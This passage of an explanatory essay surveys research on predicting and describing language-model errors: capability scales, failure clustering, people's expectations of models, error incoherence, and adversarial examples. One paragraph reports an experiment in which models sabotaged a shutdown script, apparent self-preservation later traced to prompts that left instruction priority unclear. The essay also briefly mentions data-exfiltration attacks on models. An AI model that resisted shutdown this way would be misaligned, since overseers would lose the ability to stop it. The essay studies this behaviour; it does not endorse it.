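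The scales can explain results that look contradictory. In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark whose typical question rates 2 on that scale, but only 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, where typical reasoning demands are 4 or 5. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, which demands less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge.

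To predict success on single questions, the researchers trained a *random forest*, which averages the votes of many decision trees, on the 19 numbers for each question. They trained a separate forest for each of 15 language models and compared these forests with two predictors that used the question's text. One was a random forest that used the average embedding of the question's words. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict success from the text.

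They also measured *calibration error*, the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates. If a predictor gives a group of questions a 70% chance and the model answers 68% of them correctly, the gap for that group is 0.02. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more accurate models counting for more:

| Questions to predict | Measure | 19 ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
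|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Tasks absent from training | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Benchmarks absent from training | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the readable ratings ranked questions as well as the trained Llama did. On new benchmarks, the ratings did better than the Llama for all 15 models. The text-based predictors had probably learned clues that worked only on the benchmarks they had seen, whereas a rating such as "needs four steps of logic" means much the same on any benchmark. This matters to an overseer, who usually has to judge questions unlike those in any test.

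The ratings' advantage over the trained Llama was smallest for the six models that reason at length before answering, which are the most like today's leading models. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored between 0.68 and 0.73 for these six, and the trained Llama between 0.65 and 0.70. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the ratings scored 0.710 and the trained Llama 0.704. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks contained too few questions hard enough to challenge such models.

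### How much the match proves

The methods compared with the ratings were fairly weak. Averaging word embeddings discards word order, and this method did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. The trained Llama was much smaller than GPT-4o, which rated the questions. Some of the ratings' success may therefore come from GPT-4o's greater ability rather than from the human concepts. When the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama rate the questions instead, its ratings agreed less well with people's and were moderately worse at predicting success. A fairer comparison would use a model as strong as GPT-4o, trained to predict errors without the scales.

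Equal scores also don't show that two predictors catch the same errors. Each could rank 84% of the pairs correctly but get different pairs wrong. A more direct test would give one predictor both the ratings and the text. If it did clearly better than a predictor given only the ratings, the text would contain some pattern that the ratings don't capture.

The ratings are easy to read, but the rule that combines them is much harder to follow. It is a forest of decision trees, which nobody could apply by hand, and one way a description can fail is by needing a long combination of simple conditions. However, Zhou and colleagues report that predictions from only six of the scales are comparably good, which suggests that a much shorter rule might work.

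Zhou and colleagues also tried Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions by educational goals such as comprehension or analysis, and a set of six task types such as summarizing and retrieving information. Both predicted success less well than the 18 scales. If the researchers had tested only these two sets of labels, they might have concluded that the errors did not follow human categories.

School subjects appear to be poor categories for describing models' errors. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that subject expertise explained little of the variation in language models' performance across prediction tasks. Performance varied widely even between tasks that used the same dataset. The models were also unreliable when asked to rate their own skill at a task from its description.

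A model's forecast for an individual question is more informative. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), language models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Most were better than random guessing at predicting which tasks they would solve, but all overestimated how many.

### Grouping questions by which models fail them

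Zhou and colleagues tested how well human concepts predict errors. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) instead used software to group the errors themselves. Saban gave 18 language models 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading commercial models failed.

Each task received an embedding of its text and a list of 18 numbers recording which models had passed it. The method scales both lists to the same length and joins them:

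combined list = [α × meaning, (1 − α) × pass/fail record]

Saban sets α to 0.1. Squared distances depend on the squares of the weights, so a difference in meaning counts only 1/81 as much as an equal difference in the pass/fail record. The program then compresses the lists, looks for dense clusters, and leaves isolated tasks unassigned.

The method produced 25 groups, of which 86.7% contained tasks from at least two benchmarks. Some groups combined factual questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with short programming tasks from MBPP. Grouping by meaning alone left 45.2% of the tasks unassigned, compared with 3.0% for the chosen setting. Saban concludes that knowing which models fail a task is more useful for organizing failures than knowing the task's content.

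If that is right, models' failures may not follow the categories that people would use. But a method that groups tasks almost entirely by who failed them will put tasks with the same record together, whatever their subject. The full results are also less one-sided than the comparison of 3.0% with 45.2%:

| Weight on meaning (α) | Groups | Tasks unassigned | Groups with two or more benchmarks | Silhouette |
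|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (failures only) | 16 | 20.3% | 81.2% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 25 | 3.0% | 86.7% | 0.119 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 23.7% | 78.6% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 26.2% | 66.7% | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 16.4% | 25.0% | 0.08 |
| 1 (meaning only) | 15 | 45.2% | 40.0% | 0.09 |

The *silhouette* measures how cleanly the groups separate. For each task, let a be its average distance to the other tasks in its group and b its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The silhouette is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b) over the tasks, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. All six scores are low, and the chosen setting has the fourth highest. Grouping by failures alone left a fifth of the tasks unassigned, so the 3.0% figure is not typical of grouping by failures.

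Saban defends the low score with a test that shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times. No shuffle scored as high as the real results. But the test kept the original groups instead of forming new ones from each shuffle. Groups fit the data they were formed from better than they fit shuffled data, even if they formed by chance.

The pass/fail table was also missing 55.2% of its entries, and 12 of the 18 models had no results for three of the benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with the model's average. Filling the gaps with zeros instead produced 10 groups with a silhouette of 0.774, so both the number of groups and their apparent quality depend heavily on how one fills the gaps.

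The gaps in the results may explain why knowledge questions and programming tasks ended up together. Only six models had real results for MBPP, and the four leading models all failed 453 of its 491 hard tasks. Those 453 tasks can differ only in whether the other two models passed them, so they have at most four different pass/fail records. Many of the MMLU questions have the same gaps, and the four leading models all failed 356 of the 500 in the study. These two benchmarks account for 809 of the 836 tasks that all four failed. An MMLU question and an MBPP task could therefore have identical records and nothing else in common.

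A fault in the scoring probably caused many of these failures. On a group of questions about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% while Llama 3 70B, a much older and weaker model, failed 7%. It is also implausible that leading models of 2026 would fail 71% of MMLU, since Zhou and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o correctly answered 87.6% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same test. If the scoring rejected correct answers on both benchmarks, the mixed groups reflect scoring errors rather than model errors.

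Saban found a fault of this kind in another part of the study, which tested three models against attacks meant to make them send out private data. For one type of attack, an automatic judge counted 73% to 100% of the trials as successful, depending on the model, but the models had only described the harmful script and had not run any network commands. Grouping the results by pattern exposed the judge's mistake, which confirms that a consistent pattern of "failures" can come from the test itself.

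FailureScope predicted which groups of tasks a model would mostly fail, even though that model was left out when the groups were formed. Its predictions, based on the results of the most similar other model, had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. But these predictions covered only tasks that were already grouped. An overseer would have to run other models on a new task before placing it in a group, so the result does not show that anything recognizable in the task predicts failure.

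GPT-5.4 labeled each group after reading five of its tasks. Saban checked the labels on an earlier version with 15 groups by having a smaller model judge whether ten tasks from each group fit its label. Only 54.7% of the tasks fit overall, compared with 93.3% for groups of arithmetic problems and 30.0% for parts of the largest group. The labels clearly miss a lot, but because of the gaps and the suspicious scores, this is weak evidence of a pattern that people cannot name.

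Failures that occur across subjects can still have ordinary names. ErrorAtlas puts omissions in algebra and medicine under one heading, and the 18 scales also apply across subjects. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) looked for questions that a large model answered correctly much more often than a smaller one from the same family. They found 115 such questions for one pair of models and 106 for another. They had a language model compare the answers and describe what the larger model had done better, then used software to group the descriptions by meaning.

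Several groups included mathematics, physics and chemistry. In many of them, the larger model used a problem's stated or implied conditions to rule out possibilities, while the smaller one relied more on trial and error. This difference is easy to understand, but clustering written descriptions will nearly always produce groups with names. Lin and Huang's examples show that people can understand a pattern that crosses subjects, but they don't show how many of the smaller models' errors it would predict.

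### What people expect a model to get wrong

Labels can predict errors even if people's expectations do not. Most users never see a list of scales and instead guess what else a model can do from its answers to a few questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step from observed answers to expected ones the *human generalization function*.

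A better model can do worse in practice if people generalize wrongly about it. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees A fail at calculus may give it only arithmetic, while a user who sees B succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, A will be right on every question it is given and B on only two-thirds.

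To measure how people generalize, the researchers asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained a model to find pairs that would change it and used more of those.

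People changed their minds in predictable ways. BERT, a small language model, predicted from the text whether a person's estimate would change with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a predictor given only whether the first answer was correct. BERT's predictions suggest that people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, a wrong answer to an easy question makes them doubt the model that answered on hard questions, but a correct answer to an easy question has little effect.

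Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to simulate people's expectations about eight language models, and compared these with the models' actual answers to 500 random pairs of questions. The score for each answer was

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the simulated person's belief that it would be right, and α is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. With those costs, it makes sense to use the model only if b is at least α / (1 + α). If a wrong answer costs 99 times as much as a right one gains, the person should be 99% sure. After rescaling the scores so that 1 was the maximum, the researchers obtained these results for four of the models:

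| How sure the person must be | Alpaca (7B) | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but worst when mistakes mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

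The reversal is small, with a difference of 0.013 between GPT-4 and Alpaca in the last row, and may be due to chance. That row depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so a score of about 0.38 means the simulated person had put the probability of a right answer at roughly 60%, as was the case for all eight models. This is stronger evidence that people cannot foresee a model's errors after seeing one answer than that they are worse at foreseeing the errors of better models. The test was also hard, because one answer to an unrelated question gives people almost no useful information.

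Some of the mistaken expectations were reasonable. Llama 2 70B correctly tracked players' positions through a series of swaps in a soccer team, then failed a nearly identical problem. It also correctly answered an economics question about savings rates but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. People who had seen the correct answers became more confident that the model would get the other questions right.

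No replication on models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, and newer models may be more consistent. Some later research still gives reason to doubt that people's expectations carry over to models. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested models on moral scenarios with slightly changed wording, and its results suggest that language models generalize based on similar wording more than similar meaning. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers who see a model give human-like answers may expect it to do as well as a person on related tasks.

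True descriptions only partly solve this problem, because people may apply them too widely. Stringham and colleagues taught users where a language model tended to succeed or fail, then asked them to predict its errors. On questions about moral scenarios, users predicted 16 failures before the lesson and only 3 afterward, and their accuracy fell. They had learned that the model usually did well on questions "related to sociology", and apparently assumed this included moral questions. When none of the descriptions fitted a question, users recognized this only 63% of the time.

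## Errors that follow no pattern in the input

Describing the inputs on which a model fails is useful only if the model tends to fail on them again. A typical stop-sign detector gives the same output every time it processes the same photograph, so its misses repeat. But a language model usually picks each word at random according to probabilities it computes, so it can answer the same question differently on a second try.

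Suppose two models each answer a four-option question ten times. The first picks the same wrong option every time. The second is right seven times and picks a different wrong option on each of the other three tries. An engineer who asks the question again can expect the same mistake from the first model, but can predict only that the second has about a 30% chance of being wrong. If the second model failed on 30% of its tries at every question, it would have no failure region for a description to pick out.

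### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is inconsistent, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the share of total error due to variance, calculated by dividing the sum of the variances over all questions by the sum of the errors.

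In the simplest version, each answer is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If y is the right answer, f is one of the model's answers and f̂ is the average of its answers, then:

mean of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̂‖² + mean of ‖f̂ − f‖²

The second model's average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), where the first option is correct. Its squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12 and its error is 0.6, which leaves a variance of 0.48. The table adds a third model, which is always wrong but spreads its answers over the three wrong options.

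| Ten answers to one question | Failure rate | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong option ten times | 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Three wrong options, chosen 4, 3 and 3 times | 100% | 1.34 | 0.66 | 33% |
| Right seven times, three different wrong options once each | 30% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

The middle row shows that incoherent errors can still be easy to predict. Nobody knows which wrong option that model will pick next, but its answer will almost certainly be wrong, and an overseer needs to know only that to decide whether to trust it.

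### Length of reasoning, difficulty and model size

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included the GPQA and MMLU benchmarks, questions about safety-related behavior such as self-preservation, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. For the multiple-choice questions, they mostly used a logarithmic version of the formula, but they report similar results with the simpler version.

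Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning in every setting. Harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held among tries at the same question, where those with longer reasoning were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

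Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently instead of pursuing a stable but wrong goal. Critics on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, disputed both the measure and the conclusion. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that incoherence measures the share of a model's errors that is inconsistent, not how much the model errs, so a model that rarely errs can score as very incoherent and a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. A reply on behalf of the paper acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

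Another post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the result about reasoning length. A long chain of plausible reasoning can perhaps justify more of the answer options than a short one. The extra scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

A more serious problem for the claim about model size is that measured incoherence can rise as a model becomes more accurate. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran invented answers through the original paper's code. A model that was right eight times out of nine on every question scored 1.0, the maximum incoherence, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. The simpler formula has much the same flaw. If a model picks one particular wrong option with probability q and is otherwise right, its squared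 bias is 2q² and its variance is 2q(1 − q), so its incoherence is 1 − q, which equals its accuracy. If the model's accuracy on such a question improved from 40% to 90%, its incoherence would rise from 0.4 to 0.9 even though its variance fell from 0.48 to 0.18.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two tries at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families. This undermines the claim that larger models answer hard questions less consistently. It weakens the finding about reasoning length less, because models are less accurate on the questions that take longest, and lower accuracy would tend to reduce the score.

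Counting the errors directly avoids the problem with shares. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had answered wrongly. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. On science questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

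### Repeated tries at easy questions

Those models are old, but a recent test of much stronger ones suggests the same conclusion. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that require the same reasoning. Each of eighteen models tried every prompt six times.

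The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

If every try had an independent 3% chance of failing, a model would get all 16 tries in a family right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If instead 3% of the prompts always failed, the rest always succeeded, and the failing prompts were scattered at random among the families, it would get all 16 right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), because only the four prompts would matter. The actual figure of 86% is much closer to 89%, so these models' errors depend mostly on the prompt and only slightly on chance differences between tries.

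The comparison cannot show what the failing prompts have in common, or whether they have anything in common. It isn't an exact measure of randomness either, because failing prompts that happened to fall in the same families would also raise the figure. The results for single prompts are more direct:

| Model | Right on all four tries | Wrong on all four | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
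| Gemini 4 Carbon | 93.8% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.9% | 14.6% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 16.4% | 31.0% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra fails on one of these prompts, it nearly always fails again. The weakest model gave mixed results almost a third of the time. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed share was 7.2%, but the share wrong on all four tries was still 2.1%. More reasoning here removed the intermittent errors and left the repeatable ones. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence in most models, even though incoherence was higher on tries where a model happened to reason for longer.

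These percentages don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one of several earlier models had failed.

### Describing a rate and describing an error

Even if nobody can predict which attempt will fail, we can describe where failures are common. In *Humanity's First Exam*, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A language model assigned these causes after reading the answers, and a second model agreed on 84% of the cases.

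The 73% is a share of the errors, not a failure rate. On the original prompt in each family, the 18 models failed an average of about 17% of the time on vision tasks and 2% on mathematics and procedures such as sorting. The description "the question depends on reading a picture" therefore identifies questions that the models get wrong more often. A company could use it to send such questions to a person, without knowing which answers would have been wrong.

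A model that fails on 17% of questions about a picture might fail on 17% of its tries at every such question. Nothing more about the input would then help predict the errors, and even the general scales of Zhou and colleagues could not improve on the stated rate. Or the model might fail every time on 17% of the questions and never on the rest, in which case something distinguishes those questions, whether or not people can name it. An engineer can tell the two cases apart by running the same questions several times. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging E answers to a question cuts the variance to 1/E of its original size but leaves the bias unchanged, so repeated tries help only with errors that vary between tries.

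The exam results suggest that the strongest models' failures have finer patterns still to be found. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models failed 78 of 108 tries on that variant, but only 11 tries on the other three prompts combined. Something about the variant must be hard for models, but the label "spatial reasoning" doesn't identify it, because it fits all four prompts equally well. More generally, a model's failure on one prompt was only weak evidence that it would fail on others in the same family. The categories describe the failure rate fairly well, but they leave out much of what makes a model fail on one prompt and succeed on a similar one.

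### Apparent randomness and unnoticed causes

Errors can also look random because they depend on a detail of the input that nobody has thought to record. The incoherence measure itself mixes the two. For GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues showed the models ten different sets of example questions before each test question, with three tries for each set. The total variance is therefore a sum:

variance = (variance between the averages for the ten sets) + (average variance within a set)

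The first part reflects sensitivity to the input, at least when there are enough tries per set to average out chance. Only the second part is randomness in the model's choice of words. A high incoherence score does not show which part is larger.

Researchers can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable next word. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) and *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) both do this and then reword the question, so any change in the answer must come from the wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* notes that such tests probably understate the problem because they try only a limited number of rewordings.

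Wording can have a large effect. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five language models grade answers using one set of instructions and four rewordings of it, with almost no randomness. Five runs with identical instructions agreed at a kappa of 0.89, but agreement across the rewordings was only 0.24. Ten people who worked from the same rewordings agreed at 0.80. Opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question cannot both be right, so some of these models' grading errors must depend on the phrasing of the instructions.

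Subasic and colleagues then tried to describe the wordings that produced agreement. They sorted the instructions by six features, such as whether they gave the model a role or specified the format of the answer, and none was consistently associated with higher agreement. They call the sensitivity "fundamentally unpredictable", but that goes further than their evidence. The test rules out only six features, which they chose after seeing the rewordings, and another feature might predict agreement. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) states more cautiously that researchers do not yet understand why prompts with the same meaning can produce completely different outputs.

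Models' answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. Graham and colleagues asked 20 short questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. The leading models almost always took the same position. The models that did vary had mostly been trained on narrow and often harmful data. In those models, the variation within a single framing was several times larger than the extra variation between framings. Other changes of wording might have had a larger effect.

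Some inconsistent behavior has a cause that is easy to describe. Graham and colleagues recall an experiment in which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish told models to work through a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that the sabotage largely stopped once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The inputs that caused the trouble were prompts that did not specify which instruction took priority, and anyone can check a new prompt for that omission.

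Similar descriptions may exist for failures in long tasks. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that much of the measured incoherence comes from models losing track of information that appeared thousands of words earlier. The post proposes repeating that information just before the decision and checking whether the error disappears. It reports no results, but if its explanation is right, "the crucial instruction came long before the decision" would describe many errors that now look random.

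## Patterns that predict but that people cannot recognize

Some errors have causes that people would miss however carefully they studied the input. The best-known cases are *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a network that recognized a photograph of a panda. Researchers then added a pattern to the pixels that was too faint for people to see, and the network labeled the photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

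An attacker with access to the network can calculate such a pattern. A digital photograph is a long list of brightness values from 0 to 255. The attacker works out how a small change to each value would affect the network's answer, moves all the values slightly in the helpful direction, and repeats. The aim is to find the altered image x′ that makes

L(x′, t) as small as possible, while ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

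where x is the original image, t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, L measures how far the network is from answering t, and ε limits the size of the change. In tests by Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, changing each value by at most 8 steps cut a standard network's accuracy from 94.1% to 0.7%.

Buckner recounts that images altered to fool one network often fooled other networks too, and that those networks even gave the same wrong labels. Researchers had first expected such an image to fool only the network that the attacker had used to create it. The quirks of a single network could not explain these shared errors.

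### Training a network on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that ordinary photographs contain patterns that help to tell the classes apart but that people cannot see. A "feature" in their sense is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. With two classes, written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is:

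- *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is clearly above zero, so that f tends to be high for one class and low for the other
- *robust* if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image
- *non-robust* if it is useful but not robust

Furriness is a robust feature because changes to an image that are too small to notice cannot remove a dog's fur. A non-robust feature depends on details so faint that such changes can reverse it.

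To test whether useful features of this kind exist, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained a network on ordinary labeled photographs.
2. They took each training photograph, say of a dog, picked a target class, say "cat", and altered the photograph imperceptibly until the network classified it as a cat.
3. They changed its label to "cat". To a person, the new training set looks like a collection of photographs with the wrong labels.
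4. They trained a new network from scratch on these photographs alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

In one version, they picked the target class at random for each photograph. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as giving every dog the target class "cat" and every cat some other class. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a reduced, nine-class version of the larger ImageNet collection.

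| Training photographs | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| (Guessing) | 10% | 11% |

In the last experimental row, the second network learned to recognize ordinary cats from altered photographs of dogs labeled "cat". If it had learned only what people can see in those photographs, it would have mislabeled nearly every ordinary dog. It must have learned the faint pattern that the alterations added, and that pattern must occur more often in real photographs of cats than in photographs of other things. If the alterations had only exploited a flaw in the first network, they would have taught the second one nothing about cats.

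The random version is slightly less conclusive, because altering the photographs can add some visible information about the new class. With the fixed rule, the visible information points to the wrong answer, so it can only lower the score.

This also explains why adversarial examples fool several networks at once. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on the relabeled photographs. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these photographs, as one would expect if the networks pick up the same faint patterns.

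### From invisible patterns to concepts that people lack

It is tempting to conclude that networks think in concepts that people lack, and that some of their failures are therefore impossible to describe. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Ordinary images contain patterns that predict the class but that people cannot recognize.
2. Adversarial errors happen because networks respond to those patterns.
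3. The patterns are real properties of the classes, and not by-products of one way of training.
4. The patterns are separate from the ones that people use.
5. So networks sort images by concepts that people lack, and no human sentence can say when those concepts will lead to an error.

Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. But a description such as "snow" can predict where a detector fails, even if the detector responds to some faint texture that comes with snow.

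Crawford and colleagues dispute the claim that adversarial errors come from predictive patterns. They argue that some are *adversarial bugs*, blind spots of one particular network that have nothing to do with the classes. To separate the two kinds, they trained four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random starting point. If an alteration adds a pattern that really predicts "cat", the copies should also see the image as more like a cat. If it exploits a bug, they should barely react. The score for each altered image is

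(change in the copies' average answer) / (typical difference between their answers to real images of the two classes)

A score of 1 means that the change to the image affects the copies as much as swapping the dog for a real cat would. A score near 0 indicates a bug. The table shows the results for a standard network on CIFAR-10.

| Largest change to any brightness value | Network's accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a score below 0.1 |
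|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 steps | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 steps | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 steps | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Bugs therefore account for many of the errors under very weak attacks and almost none under stronger ones. The exact shares depend on the cutoff chosen between the two kinds, and Crawford and colleagues believe there is no sharp boundary between them.

They also repeated the relabeling experiment with images they had altered to fool one network but not the copies. A new network trained on these images scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, about what guessing would achieve. With ordinary adversarial examples, the figures were 62.0% and 33.4%. When the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recolored the altered images slightly, the fooled network returned to the correct answer about 86% of the time, so an engineer could catch many of these errors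 without being able to describe them.

### Real features, shortcuts or artifacts

A pattern can predict the class "cat" and still reflect the training method more than it reflects cats. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that Ilyas and colleagues tested only networks that learn from labeled images, and argue that a truly informative pattern should also help networks that learn in other ways. They tried three methods that need no labels: filling in missing parts of an image, removing noise, and matching two altered versions of the same image. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned.

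Li and colleagues measured *relative usefulness*, which is the accuracy after training on images that contain only one kind of feature, divided by the accuracy after training on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score under any method was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. In the original experiment with labels, the scores were almost equal, at 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust features. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

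This weakens the claim that networks have discovered hidden properties of cats, but it matters less for failure modes, because a shortcut can cause errors in any network that uses it. The comparison also somewhat favors the paper's conclusion, because the features came from a network trained on labels. And for a method that reaches 90% accuracy on the original images, 0.307 would still mean an accuracy of about 28%, compared with 10% from guessing.

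Buckner suggests a category between real features and noise, the *artifact*, which carries information but partly reflects the instrument that produced it. A lens flare in a photograph reveals the light source's position and strength, but its shape depends on the lens. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon in mathematics. When someone approximates a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots the true value near the jump. The overshoot shows very reliably where the jump is, but gives a misleading value for the signal's height. Anyone who knows how the overshoot arises can use it safely, but nobody has a comparable theory for the patterns that networks pick up.

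A pattern that people cannot see may still be real. Buckner gives the example of birds with an extra type of color receptor, which may see striking contrasts in plumage that looks plain and dark to us. To distinguish real patterns from artifacts, Buckner recommends looking for the same pattern with several different methods and checking whether changing the pattern changes anything else in the world. The study by Li and colleagues is in effect the first kind of test, and its results suggest that the patterns are artifacts. But the patterns carried over between networks of different designs, so they are not artifacts of one particular design.

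Buckner connects this problem to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't explain why we expect emeralds to be green after that date. Goodman's answer was that people are simply used to predicting with "green". The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice the properties that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner observes that this is a reason to trust our own concepts, but not a reason to think that other concepts would predict less well. In a field such as protein folding, for which evolution did not prepare us, unfamiliar concepts might even predict better.

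The faint patterns in images are, however, more alien than "grue", because people cannot tell when they are present. "Grue" is an unnatural concept, but anyone who knows the date can apply it. Coining a new word might work for a concept that is merely unfamiliar, but it would not help people recognize these patterns.

### How foreign the patterns are

The patterns that people cannot recognize may be fragments of things people do see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that a network might respond to a small detail such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A faint change to an image that triggers this response could look like meaningless noise to people, even though the network learned the response from real whiskers.

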